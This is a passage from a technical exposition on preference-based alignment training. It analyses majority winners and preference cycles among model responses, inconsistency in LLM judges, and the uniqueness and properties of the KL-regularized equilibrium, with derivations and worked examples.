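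The third problem is paraphrases. In the Luce model, how much a person likes one response is independent of how much they like any other. But real responses include many wordings of the same answer, and someone who prefers curry to lasagne will usually prefer it in any wording. Suppose a prompt has 500 wordings of "yes" and 500 of "no", and every "yes" beats every "no" by 60 to 40. There may well be no majority winner among the 1,000 responses, because the wordings of "yes" can form cycles among themselves. The equilibrium then mixes different wordings of "yes" and never answers "no", even though 40% of people prefer "no".

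Small differences between wordings are enough to leave preferences without a majority winner. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of a response, unlike exact copies, can alter the unpenalized equilibrium no matter how close they are to the original. If "Paris" is the majority winner and we replace it with three wordings of the same answer that beat one another in a cycle by 50.1 to 49.9, the equilibrium goes from one response to three.

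Counting only answers that differ in substance makes n much smaller, and majority winners are common when n is small. For three responses, Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random and found that about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. With three responses and no ties, a majority winner is missing exactly when there is a cycle, so about 94% of the mixes had a winner. They call 6% "not small", though it is far below the near-certainty in their theorem. Neither figure measures real preferences, because both depend on an assumed way of generating them. The two figures do show that a majority winner can be missing rarely or almost always, depending on what counts as a different response.

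### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Developers often use a language model in place of human judges, and researchers have measured how consistent such judges are. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored answers from many models. They took the answers of three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair. To reduce the effect of order, they showed each pair in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results. The share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive was as follows:

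| Models whose answers were compared | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% | 20.87% |

The share of strict cycles may be lower, since ties can also violate transitivity.

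A judge that flipped a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that. On more than 96% of the instructions, reversing the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one of the three pairs, so its cycles are weak evidence of a real pattern in its preferences.

GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but order affected it too. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced its violations by 17% to 44%. Some violations remained even on instructions where order never changed its preference, so order doesn't explain all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Changing the judge's prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced the violations slightly,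 and asking the judge to reason step by step increased them, even though it made the judge less sensitive to order. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from changing prompts as limited.

Both judges date from 2023, and the stronger one was far more consistent, so these rates may not hold for current models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations didn't depend on how close the three models were in quality, but GPT-4-Turbo's were most common when all three were about equally good. This matters for training because a well-trained policy chooses mostly among good answers that differ little. If a developer trains on a judge's preferences, the game includes the judge's errors, and a cycle caused by tiny errors can force as much mixing as one caused by strong preferences.

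The same is true of a preference model trained on human choices. In the summarization experiments of Munos and colleagues, the preference model agreed with human raters on at most about 78% of the test comparisons. Errors that frequent could give the model's preferences cycles that people's preferences don't have, or remove cycles that people's preferences do have.

These rates also don't measure how often a longer list of answers has no majority winner, since a fourth answer may beat all three in a cycle. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research on games of skill, which found that cycles were most common among middling strategies and rarer among the best. If answers to prompts follow the same pattern, many cycles will be among answers that all lose to a majority winner. However, GPT-4-Turbo's rate was higher among similar models, which suggests that cycles may also be common among the best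 answers to a prompt, since those are often close in quality.

### A policy that beats all the others

Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies for summarizing Reddit posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They estimated each win rate from 2,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. One policy, MD1, beat all 13 others. Its narrowest win was 53.0% against MD3, a policy trained by the same method with a different setting. If players could choose only among these 14 policies, the equilibrium would be to choose MD1 every time.

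The table also contains a cycle among three policies that all lose to MD1. The policy trained on a reward model beat the one trained by playing against itself (51.1%), which beat a policy called EMA2\* (51.2%), which beat the reward-trained policy (51.0%). All three leads are within the margin of error, so the cycle may be noise.

MD1's wins don't show that individual prompts have majority winners, because each win rate is an average over many posts, and averaging can hide cycles. Suppose that on half the prompts, policy A beats both B and C by 80 to 20. On the other half, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Overall, A beats B by 70 to 30 and C by 60 to 40, even though half the prompts have a cycle.

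Averaging preferences over prompts can also create cycles. Suppose everyone agrees on how to rank the answers to each of three prompts: A, B, C on the first; B, C, A on the second; and C, A, B on the third. Every prompt has a unanimous winner, but on average A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is the same cycle as in the dinner example, with prompts in place of people. A model can answer each prompt differently, so at equilibrium it would always give the winning answer to each prompt.

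Xu and colleagues' results show that averaging hides violations in practice. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models had violations on individual instructions, but no cycles when averaged over all the instructions.

Another reason MD1's wins don't settle the question is that MD1 can itself give many different summaries of the same post. An equilibrium policy, whether pure or mixed, never has a win rate below one half, so a policy that had learned a good mixture could also have beaten the other 13.

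### Human votes

One of the largest collections of human comparisons comes from LMArena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed the equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a model and the pooled votes determine the win rates. The equilibrium put all its probability on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so players had no reason to mix models.

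Grouping voters by the language of their prompts revealed large disagreements between groups. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the chance that two randomly chosen language groups favoured different models was between 42% and 47%. These figures don't measure cycles, because each group could have a clear winner of its own.

Khalaf and colleagues also give an invented example of what pooling can hide. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Each of these preferences has a margin of 80 to 20. If English speakers make up more than half of the voters, model 1 beats both others in the pooled vote, which hides the cycle among Spanish speakers. If they make up less than half, the pooled vote has a cycle even though English speakers have a clear winner.

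Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, respond to this problem by estimating a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. Each context has votes on only a few of the possible pairs, so their method estimates the rest from other contexts. They prove a limit on how far errors in the estimated preferences can shift the equilibrium, but the limit loosens as regularization weakens and disappears without it. An equilibrium computed without regularization may therefore look mixed on one prompt because of estimation error.

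None of these studies measures how often people's preferences over the possible answers to one prompt lack a majority winner. LMArena's votes are poorly suited to this because voters write their own prompts, and few prompts get more than a handful of votes. A direct test would need many people to compare the same answers. Telling a 52 to 48 lead from a tie takes about 2,400 votes for each pair of answers, and 20 answers form 190 pairs, so a complete table for one prompt would take about 456,000 votes. Checking whether one suspected winner beats the other 19 answers would take only about 46,000. If it did beat them all, that would be enough to show that the equilibrium doesn't have to mix.

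## What the KL penalty does to the equilibrium

Without a KL penalty, people's preferences alone determine whether the equilibrium is random. Adding a penalty of any strength makes the equilibrium give positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy μ, so μ alone then determines whether it is random. Preferences and the penalty strength τ affect only how likely each of those responses is. These results follow from a formula for the equilibrium.

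### The fixed-point formula

Suppose one player chooses a policy π while the opponent's policy π' stays fixed. The player then maximizes its win rate minus its own penalty:

P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) [ P(y ≻ π') − τ log( π(y) / μ(y) ) ],

where P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of the single response y against π'. Now build another policy, q, by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's win rate:

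q(y) = μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π') / τ ) / Z.

The number Z is the sum of μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives P(y ≻ π') = τ log(q(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. When we substitute this into the player's payoff, μ cancels and the payoff becomes

τ log Z − τKL(π, q).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the player's only best reply.

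In equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to the other's. If both use the same policy π, it must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) = μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ) / Z, or π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) also derive this formula from the two players' best replies. They state it in logits, the numbers a network converts into probabilities. In equilibrium, each response's logit is its reference logit plus its win rate divided by τ, up to a constant shared by all responses.

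Standard RLHF with a KL penalty has almost the same solution, with the reward r(y) in place of the win rate. Each response's reward is fixed, so the formula gives the policy directly. In a preference game, π appears on both sides of the formula, because a response's win rate depends on how often the opponent gives each response. The equilibrium is a *fixed point*, meaning that putting it into the right-hand side returns the same policy.

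Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π(y) / π(y') = [ μ(y) / μ(y') ] × exp( [ P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π) ] / τ ).

So τ sets the scale on which differences in win rate matter. If τ is 0.1 and y has a win rate 10 percentage points higher than y', the ratio of y's probability to that of y' is 2.7 times what it was under μ. If the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, the ratio changes by only 1%.

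### Why there is only one equilibrium

The right-hand side of the formula maps each policy to a policy, and small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a continuous map leaves at least one policy unchanged, and that policy is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove existence with the minimax theorem instead.

To see that there is only one, suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the formula. For every response that μ gives, taking logarithms and subtracting one formula from the other leads to

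τ [ log π(y) − log ρ(y) ] = P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ) + c,

where c is the same for every response. Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over the responses. The constant drops out because both policies' probabilities sum to one. The left side becomes τ[KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π)], and the right side becomes

P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0.

The two divergences therefore add up to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero, and π and ρ are the same policy.

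The proof's only assumption about preferences is that the two win rates in any comparison add up to one, so preferences can be transitive, cyclic, tied or unanimous. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explicitly allows preference probabilities of 0 and 1. When τ is zero, the left side is zero for any two policies, so the argument can't rule out a second equilibrium. The earlier table of four responses, which has several mixed equilibria without a penalty, has only one equilibrium with it.

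The proof above assumes that both players use the same policy. Munos and colleagues use a more general version that compares two pairs of policies, where each pair has one policy for each player. Four of its eight preference terms add up to 2 and the other four subtract 2, which leaves only the KL terms, so there is a single equilibrium pair. Swapping the players' policies in that pair also gives an equilibrium pair, and since there is only one, the two policies must be identical. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, credit Ye and colleagues with proving this.

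The same cancellation limits how far errors in the preference model can move the equilibrium. Suppose π is the equilibrium for the true preferences, ρ is the equilibrium for estimated ones, and no estimate is off by more than ε. The right side of the summed equation is then at most ε times D, the total of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, the left side is at least τD², so D is at most ε/τ. With τ at 0.1, errors of up to one percentage point can shift at most 5% of the probability from some responses to others. A sudden jump like the one when the dinner cycle broke therefore can't happen with a penalty, although the equilibrium can still change steeply if τ is small.

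The equilibrium is also unique for conversations with several turns. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this for a model that exchanges messages with a user when people compare only the finished conversations. The result also covers a single response if each token counts as a step. They show that the KL divergence between two policies over a whole conversation equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so penalizing every token is equivalent to penalizing the whole response.

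Penalties other than KL divergence also work. *RSPO* (2025) argues that a unique equilibrium exists with other convex penalties. Uniqueness requires the penalty to be strictly convex, meaning that the penalty for a mixture of two different policies is always less than the average of their separate penalties. A constant penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and it leaves all the equilibria of the plain game in place.

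### The quantal response equilibrium

The regularized equilibrium is a version of the *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) describes the most common form, in which the player sees each option's payoff with random noise from a Gumbel distribution added, and picks the option that looks best. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(payoff/λ), where a larger λ means more noise. Options with higher payoffs are therefore more likely, but every option has some chance of being chosen.

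*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) defines the same equilibrium without referring to noise: each player maximizes its payoff plus an entropy bonus. When μ is uniform, the KL penalty is equivalent to adding this bonus, and the fixed-point formula reduces to π(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which is McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium with λ equal to τ.

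For any other μ, moving the reference probability into the exponent gives

π(y) ∝ exp( [ P(y ≻ π) + τ log μ(y) ] / τ ).

This is the quantal response equilibrium of a game in which τ log μ(y) is added to the payoff of each response. Since log μ(y) is never positive, the added term lowers payoffs, especially for responses that are rare under μ. With τ at 0.1, a response that is a thousand times less likely than another under μ needs a win rate 69 percentage points higher to be equally likely at equilibrium.

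The results of Sokota and colleagues also cover KL penalties toward a non-uniform policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already used such penalties in two-player zero-sum games, with a separate reference policy and penalty strength for each player. Uniqueness extends beyond two players. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) finds that a game between networked players whose payoffs sum to zero can have many Nash equilibria but only one quantal response equilibrium for each positive τ.

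### Which responses the equilibrium keeps

The exponential in the fixed-point formula is always positive and finite, so π(y) is positive exactly when μ(y) is positive. If μ gives positive probability to more than one response, the regularized equilibrium is mixed, even if everyone prefers the same response. It can also include responses that no unregularized equilibrium includes, such as those outside the Smith set.

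The logarithm in the KL divergence keeps the probability of every response above zero. As π(y) falls toward zero, the term −τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) grows without limit, so eventually raising π(y) slightly reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the win rate. A penalty based on squared differences between probabilities has no such term. It makes the equilibrium unique but can let the probability of unpopular responses fall to zero.

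If μ always gives one response, so does the regularized equilibrium, because any other policy has an infinite penalty. In the dinner question, the equilibrium without the penalty is an equal mixture of three dishes, but with the penalty, the model always answers "curry" if μ does. The penalty also excludes the majority winner if μ never gives it, however small τ is.

In practice, a neural network gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so μ gives every possible response some probability too. The regularized equilibrium of a language model is therefore always mixed, whatever people prefer. We can learn about their preferences only from the sizes of the probabilities.

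These results concern probability distributions, but training changes network weights. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, point out this gap in a related game where one model writes faulty reasoning steps and another tries to detect them. Proofs of equilibrium rely on the fact that a mixture of two policies is also a policy, but averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't produce the mixture of their policies. Juneja and colleagues note that there may be no set of weights that produces the equilibrium, and that even if one exists, gradient-based training may not find it. The formula therefore describes the policy that training aims for, which may differ from the one the trained model ends up with.

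### How far the equilibrium can be from the reference policy

A win rate is never below 0 or above 1, so the factor exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). Z is an average of these factors, weighted by μ, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives the limits that Kang states for every response μ gives:

e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(y) / μ(y) ≤ e^(1/τ).

When τ is 1, no probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2.7. When τ is 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000.

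To find a limit on the KL divergence, take the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y) and average it over the responses that π gives. By definition, this average is KL(π, μ). The average win rate of π against itself is one half, so

KL(π, μ) = 1/(2τ) − log Z.

Since Z is at least 1, the divergence is at most 1/(2τ), or 5 when τ is 0.1. The same equation improves the lower limit on π(y)/μ(y). A divergence can't be negative, so log Z is at most 1/(2τ), and every response keeps at least e^(−1/(2τ)) of its reference probability. At τ = 0.1, that fraction is one in 148 instead of one in 22,000. A response that μ gives 10% of the time will appear, on average, at least once in about 1,500 answers, even if it loses every comparison with a different response.

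The upper limit matters most for long responses, because any exact long text has a very low probability under μ. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under μ given the tokens before it. The whole response then has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With τ at 0.1, the equilibrium can produce it at most about once in 64,000 answers, even if everyone prefers it to all others. If every exact text is this unlikely under μ, the penalty guarantees that the equilibrium includes a great many different texts.

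The KL penalty doesn't guarantee many different answers. The limits also apply to the total probability of a group of responses, such as all the wordings of "curry". If μ gives some wording of "curry" a third of the time, the upper limit at τ = 0.1 doesn't prevent the equilibrium policy from recommending curry nearly every time.

Another way to measure the distance from μ uses the equilibrium's win rate against it. Multiplying log(π(y)/μ(y)) by π(y) − μ(y) and adding up over the responses, as in the uniqueness proof, gives

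KL(π, μ) + KL(μ, π) = [ P(π ≻ μ) − ½ ] / τ.

The regularized equilibrium therefore beats the reference policy unless the two are identical. If τ is 0.1 and the equilibrium beats μ 70% of the time, the two divergences must add up to 2, whatever people's preferences are. A developer can estimate all three quantities by sampling, so they could use this relation to check a trained model. If the two sides clearly differ, the model hasn't reached the regularized equilibrium.

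### Strong penalties

As τ grows, both e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) approach 1, so the equilibrium approaches μ. At τ = 10, every probability is within about 11% of its reference value. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) proves the same limit for games with many steps.

Increasing τ never moves the equilibrium further from μ, as measured by KL(π, μ). To prove this, we compare the equilibria for a smaller and a larger τ. Under its own τ, each has a payoff of at least one half against the other. The two win rates sum to one, so adding the inequalities cancels them and shows that the equilibrium for the larger τ has a smaller or equal divergence.

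Whether a stronger KL penalty makes answers more varied depends on μ. If μ is uniform, a smaller divergence from it means higher entropy, so a stronger penalty never reduces variety. But if μ nearly always answers "curry", a strong penalty can turn the mixed equilibrium of a preference cycle into a policy that nearly always answers "curry" too.

### Weak penalties

As τ falls to zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches an unregularized one. If there are several, it approaches the one closest to μ in KL divergence. Here the game includes only responses with positive probability under μ, because the regularized equilibrium gives all others zero probability.

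Let π_τ be the regularized equilibrium and σ any unregularized equilibrium. No policy can hold π_τ below one half in the penalized game, so

P(π_τ ≻ σ) − τKL(π_τ, μ) + τKL(σ, μ) ≥ ½.

But σ is an equilibrium of the plain game, so P(π_τ ≻ σ) is at most ½. The penalty terms must make up any shortfall, which is possible only if

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(σ, μ).

So for every τ, the regularized equilibrium is at least as close to μ as any unregularized equilibrium is.

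The next step is to show that π_τ approaches the set of unregularized equilibria. Let it play against an opponent who always gives y. That opponent's divergence from μ is log(1/μ(y)), and the same kind of inequality gives

P(π_τ ≻ y) ≥ ½ − τ log(1/μ(y)).

As τ falls to zero, the right side rises to one half for every response. Any policy that π_τ approaches therefore passes the one-half test, so it is an unregularized equilibrium. By the previous inequality, it is also at least as close to μ as any other unregularized equilibrium.

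Only one policy can fit this description. If two policies pass the one-half test, so does any mixture of them. If they were different but equally close to μ, an even mixture would be closer, because KL divergence is strictly convex. So π_τ has only one possible limit.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this closest equilibrium the KL projection of μ. They use it, with the starting policy as μ, to predict where a training method with no penalty will end up if it converges. If the starting policy is uniform, the projection is the equilibrium with the highest entropy. A different penalty may select a different equilibrium. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019), a quadratic penalty that shrinks to zero leads to the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares.

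Chen and colleagues object that regularization biases the solution. It does, unless μ is already an equilibrium of the unregularized game. The regularized equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that μ does. If it were also an equilibrium of the unregularized game, all those responses would have a win rate of exactly one half against it. The exponential factors would then all be equal, so the formula would return μ itself.

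The bias may be large when responses are long. For the 200-token response in the earlier example, log(1/μ(y)) is about 21, so the lower bound on the equilibrium's win rate against that response is above zero only if τ is below about 0.024. The limit as τ falls to zero is a poor guide to equilibria at larger values of τ, where an excellent but rare response may still beat the trained policy most of the time.

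### How the reference policy chooses among ties

If there is a majority winner, it is the only unregularized equilibrium, so all other responses fade away as τ falls to zero. Ties are different. Suppose several top responses tie with one another and beat everything else. Every mixture of them is an unregularized equilibrium, and the one closest to μ keeps them in their original proportions. To see why, write T for the set of tied responses, μ(T) for their total probability under μ, and μ_T for μ restricted to them and rescaled to add up to one. For any policy π that gives only responses in T,

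KL(π, μ) = KL(π, μ_T) + log(1/μ(T)).

The last term is fixed, so the divergence is smallest when π equals μ_T. If μ answers "Paris" 30% of the time and "It's Paris" 10% of the time, the limit is 75% "Paris" and 25% "It's Paris". The game allows this variety but doesn't require it, and the proportions come from μ. Lowering τ therefore doesn't remove all the variety that comes from μ.

Rescaling μ works only if every mixture of the tied responses is an equilibrium. At the point where the dinner cycle breaks, curry and stew tie, but every equilibrium gives curry at least half the time. If μ gives stew twice as often as curry, the rescaled μ would give curry only a third of the time, so the closest equilibrium is an even split.

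The reference policy also determines which equilibrium is the limit when an unregularized game without ties has several equilibria. In the earlier game with responses A, B, C and D, every mixture of the two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If μ is uniform, the limit is about 29% A, 12% B, 18% C and 41% D. This policy uses all four responses, although neither of the two equilibria being mixed does.

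As the penalty goes to zero, a preference game always has exactly one limit for a given μ, but a game that isn't constant-sum may have more than one. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) studies a game in which three players each choose one of two sides and want to be in the minority. If two players choose opposite sides, the result is an equilibrium however the third mixes between the sides. Of these mixtures, only the even split is a limit of quantal response equilibria, but some pure equilibria are limits too.

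With a penalty, near-ties have almost the same effect as exact ties. Suppose "Paris" beats "It's Paris" 50.1% of the time, and the two do equally well against every other answer. Without a penalty, that lead is enough to eliminate "It's Paris". With τ at 0.1, it changes their ratio by at most 1%, so they appear in nearly the same proportions as under μ. If μ gives them equally often, τ has to fall to about 0.0004 before "Paris" becomes ten times as common.

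## Telling the two sources of randomness apart

A KL penalty always leaves the equilibrium mixed if μ is mixed, so we can't tell where a model's variety comes from just by seeing that its answers vary. Their win rates are more informative. Two small games, one with a majority winner and one with a cycle, show what to look for in the win rates.

### Two responses with a majority winner

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and the policy gives A with probability p. Against this policy, A has a win rate of 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p, and B has a win rate of 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.3p. The difference is 0.3 whatever p is, so the fixed-point formula gives the equilibrium directly:

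log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( μ(A) / μ(B) ) + 0.3/τ.

If μ gives the two responses equally often, the equilibrium is as follows:

| τ | Probability of A | Entropy | Effective number of responses | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 1.98 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 1.21 | 0.214 |
| 0.03 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

A is the majority winner, so all the randomness comes from the penalty. At τ = 0.1 the model still gives B about once in 21 answers, although B wins only 21% of comparisons with the model's answers.

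The amount of randomness also depends on μ. If μ gives A 1% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A only 17% of the time, even though four people in five prefer A. A becomes the more common answer only when τ falls below about 0.065.

### Three responses in a cycle

Now suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3, as in the original dinner question.

By the three-cycle formula, the equilibrium without a penalty gives each response a third of the time. Let μ give them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the policy's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the win rates against it are

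- y₁: ½ + (p₂ − p₃)/6
- y₂: ½ + (p₃ − p₁)/6
- y₃: ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/6

These win rates depend on the policy, so the fixed-point formula needs a numerical solution:

| τ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Entropy | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (μ itself) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.639 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.642 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.832 | 2.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.055 | 2.87 |
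| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.093 | 2.98 |
| No penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 | 3 |

Here the penalty reduces variety because it holds the policy near a μ that is less varied than the unpenalized equilibrium. As τ falls, y₃ gains first because it beats y₁, the most common response under μ. Because y₂ loses to y₁, it drops from 10% to 7% before rising to a third. A response can therefore become rarer as the penalty weakens, even though it is more common in the unpenalized equilibrium than under μ.

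### The equal-win-rate test

In an unregularized equilibrium, every response the policy gives has a win rate of exactly one half against the policy. As in the three-cycle, none can be above one half and their weighted average is one half, so none can be below it.

With a penalty, taking logarithms of the fixed-point formula gives

log( π(y) / μ(y) ) = P(y ≻ π)/τ + a constant.

If we plot log(π/μ) against win rate, the responses therefore lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, the values are:

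| Response | Win rate against the policy | log(π/μ) |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.461 | −0.23 |
| y₂ | 0.444 | −0.40 |
| y₃ | 0.594 | 1.10 |

From y₁ to y₃, the win rate rises by 0.133 and the logarithm by 1.33, so the slope is 10, which is 1/τ. The policy gives y₁ most often even though y₁ loses more than half of its comparisons.

The response frequencies alone would not show this pattern. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) relies on a rank-order property, by which players choose options with higher payoffs more often. With a KL penalty, the ratio π/μ follows this order, but π itself need not. In the cycle, y₃ has the highest win rate, but the model gives it less than half as often as y₁.

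A network's probability for any given text can be computed without sampling, so log(π/μ) is known exactly, but win rates have to be estimated from votes. Random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line, so it is better to put the win rates on the vertical axis and look for a slope of τ, as opposed to the zero slope of an unregularized mixture. The two slopes are hard to tell apart when τ is small. At τ = 0.01, a response whose ratio π/μ is twice that of another has a win rate only 0.7 percentage points higher, and detecting that difference takes about 40,000 votes on each response.

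Unequal win rates show that the policy is not an unregularized equilibrium. If they follow the predicted line, the KL penalty explains the inequality. But unequal win rates don't show what would happen without the penalty, because they occur both in the two-response game, where A would take over completely, and in the cycle, where all three responses would remain. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how often each response beats each of the others.

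To test a prompt, a developer can sample responses, have people compare them in pairs, look for a majority winner, calculate the equilibrium without the KL penalty, and retrain the model with a smaller τ. Each step has its own sources of error.

### Sampling the responses

A small sample may miss rare responses. In the two-response game at τ = 0.1, 50 samples would miss B about 9% of the time. Missing a response is more serious when it is a majority winner that the penalty has kept rare. Suppose the cycle also includes a response y₄ that beats each of the others with probability 0.7, and μ gives y₄ once in 10,000 answers. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives y₄ about once in 1,200 answers, so 100 samples would miss it 92% of the time. The sampled responses would then form a cycle, even though the equilibrium without a penalty is to give y₄ every time.

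If no sampled response beats all the others in the sample, none of them is the majority winner, but an unsampled response could be. A response that does beat all the others may still lose to one outside the sample. Adding answers from people and other models makes both possibilities less likely but can't rule them out.

The sample will also contain many wordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. Merging the wordings before anyone votes prevents trivial differences from creating cycles. The straight-line relation still holds for merged answers if all wordings of an answer have the same win rate, and it holds approximately if those win rates differ by much less than τ. After merging, however, developers usually have to estimate each answer's probability by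 counting samples.

People also need to compare individual responses, because whole policies can form a cycle even when one response beats all the others. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. The first policy picks with equal probability from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 5/9 of the time. But 9 is still the majority winner, so the equilibrium is to give it every time.

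### Estimating win rates and finding a majority winner

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that when people who have no preference choose at random, the recorded choices still lead to the same equilibrium on average. But people may favour whichever response comes first, so the order of the responses should also be random.

Near-ties cause more trouble. Suppose 20 responses are all equally good and random error decides which one appears to win each comparison. On average, 285 of the 1,140 groups of three will appear to form cycles. The chance that one response appears to beat all 19 others is 20/2¹⁹, or about 1 in 26,000. In the estimated table, the game will therefore almost always appear to require mixing, even though any single response would be an equilibrium.

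Language-model judges are also prone to cycles among answers of similar quality, and *ELSPR* suggests that the same can happen when each answer is better in a different respect. Treating a pair as undecided is safer when one answer's lead is within the margin of error.

Some methods for finding a majority winner assume that one exists. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* that these methods may report a winner when there is none, with no sign of the error. The paper therefore combines the search for a winner with a test of whether one exists. Diagnosing the source of randomness requires such a test because the diagnosis depends on whether there is a winner.

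The number of votes needed to establish who wins a comparison is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. Distinguishing a two-to-one win from a tie takes only about 35 votes, while a 52-to-48 win takes the 2,400 given earlier. Confirming many wins at once takes more votes per pair. If a majority winner beats each of 19 rivals by 52 to 48, then with 2,400 votes per pair it will win all 19 comparisons only 62% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 4,800 votes per pair, or 92,000 in total.

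Sometimes fewer votes are enough. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, find the winner by ruling out every other option, which takes only one loss for each. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, but C beats B by 80 to 20. A few votes between B and C are enough to rule out B, although finding an opponent as strong as C also takes votes. The method assumes that a majority winner exists. Without that assumption, ruling out everything except A doesn't prove that A wins. But the same idea works well for showing that there is no winner, which takes one clear loss for every response. In the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, three comparisons with a modest number of votes each would be enough.

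### Solving the game without the penalty

Once the table is complete, a linear program can find an unregularized equilibrium. It chooses the probabilities π(y) and a number v to

maximize v, subject to Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y') ≥ v for every response y',

where the sum is over y, and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. The highest possible v is always one half. The solution shows which responses the policy would give without a penalty, and how often. As Khalaf and colleagues note, this takes only polynomial time, so collecting the votes is the expensive part.

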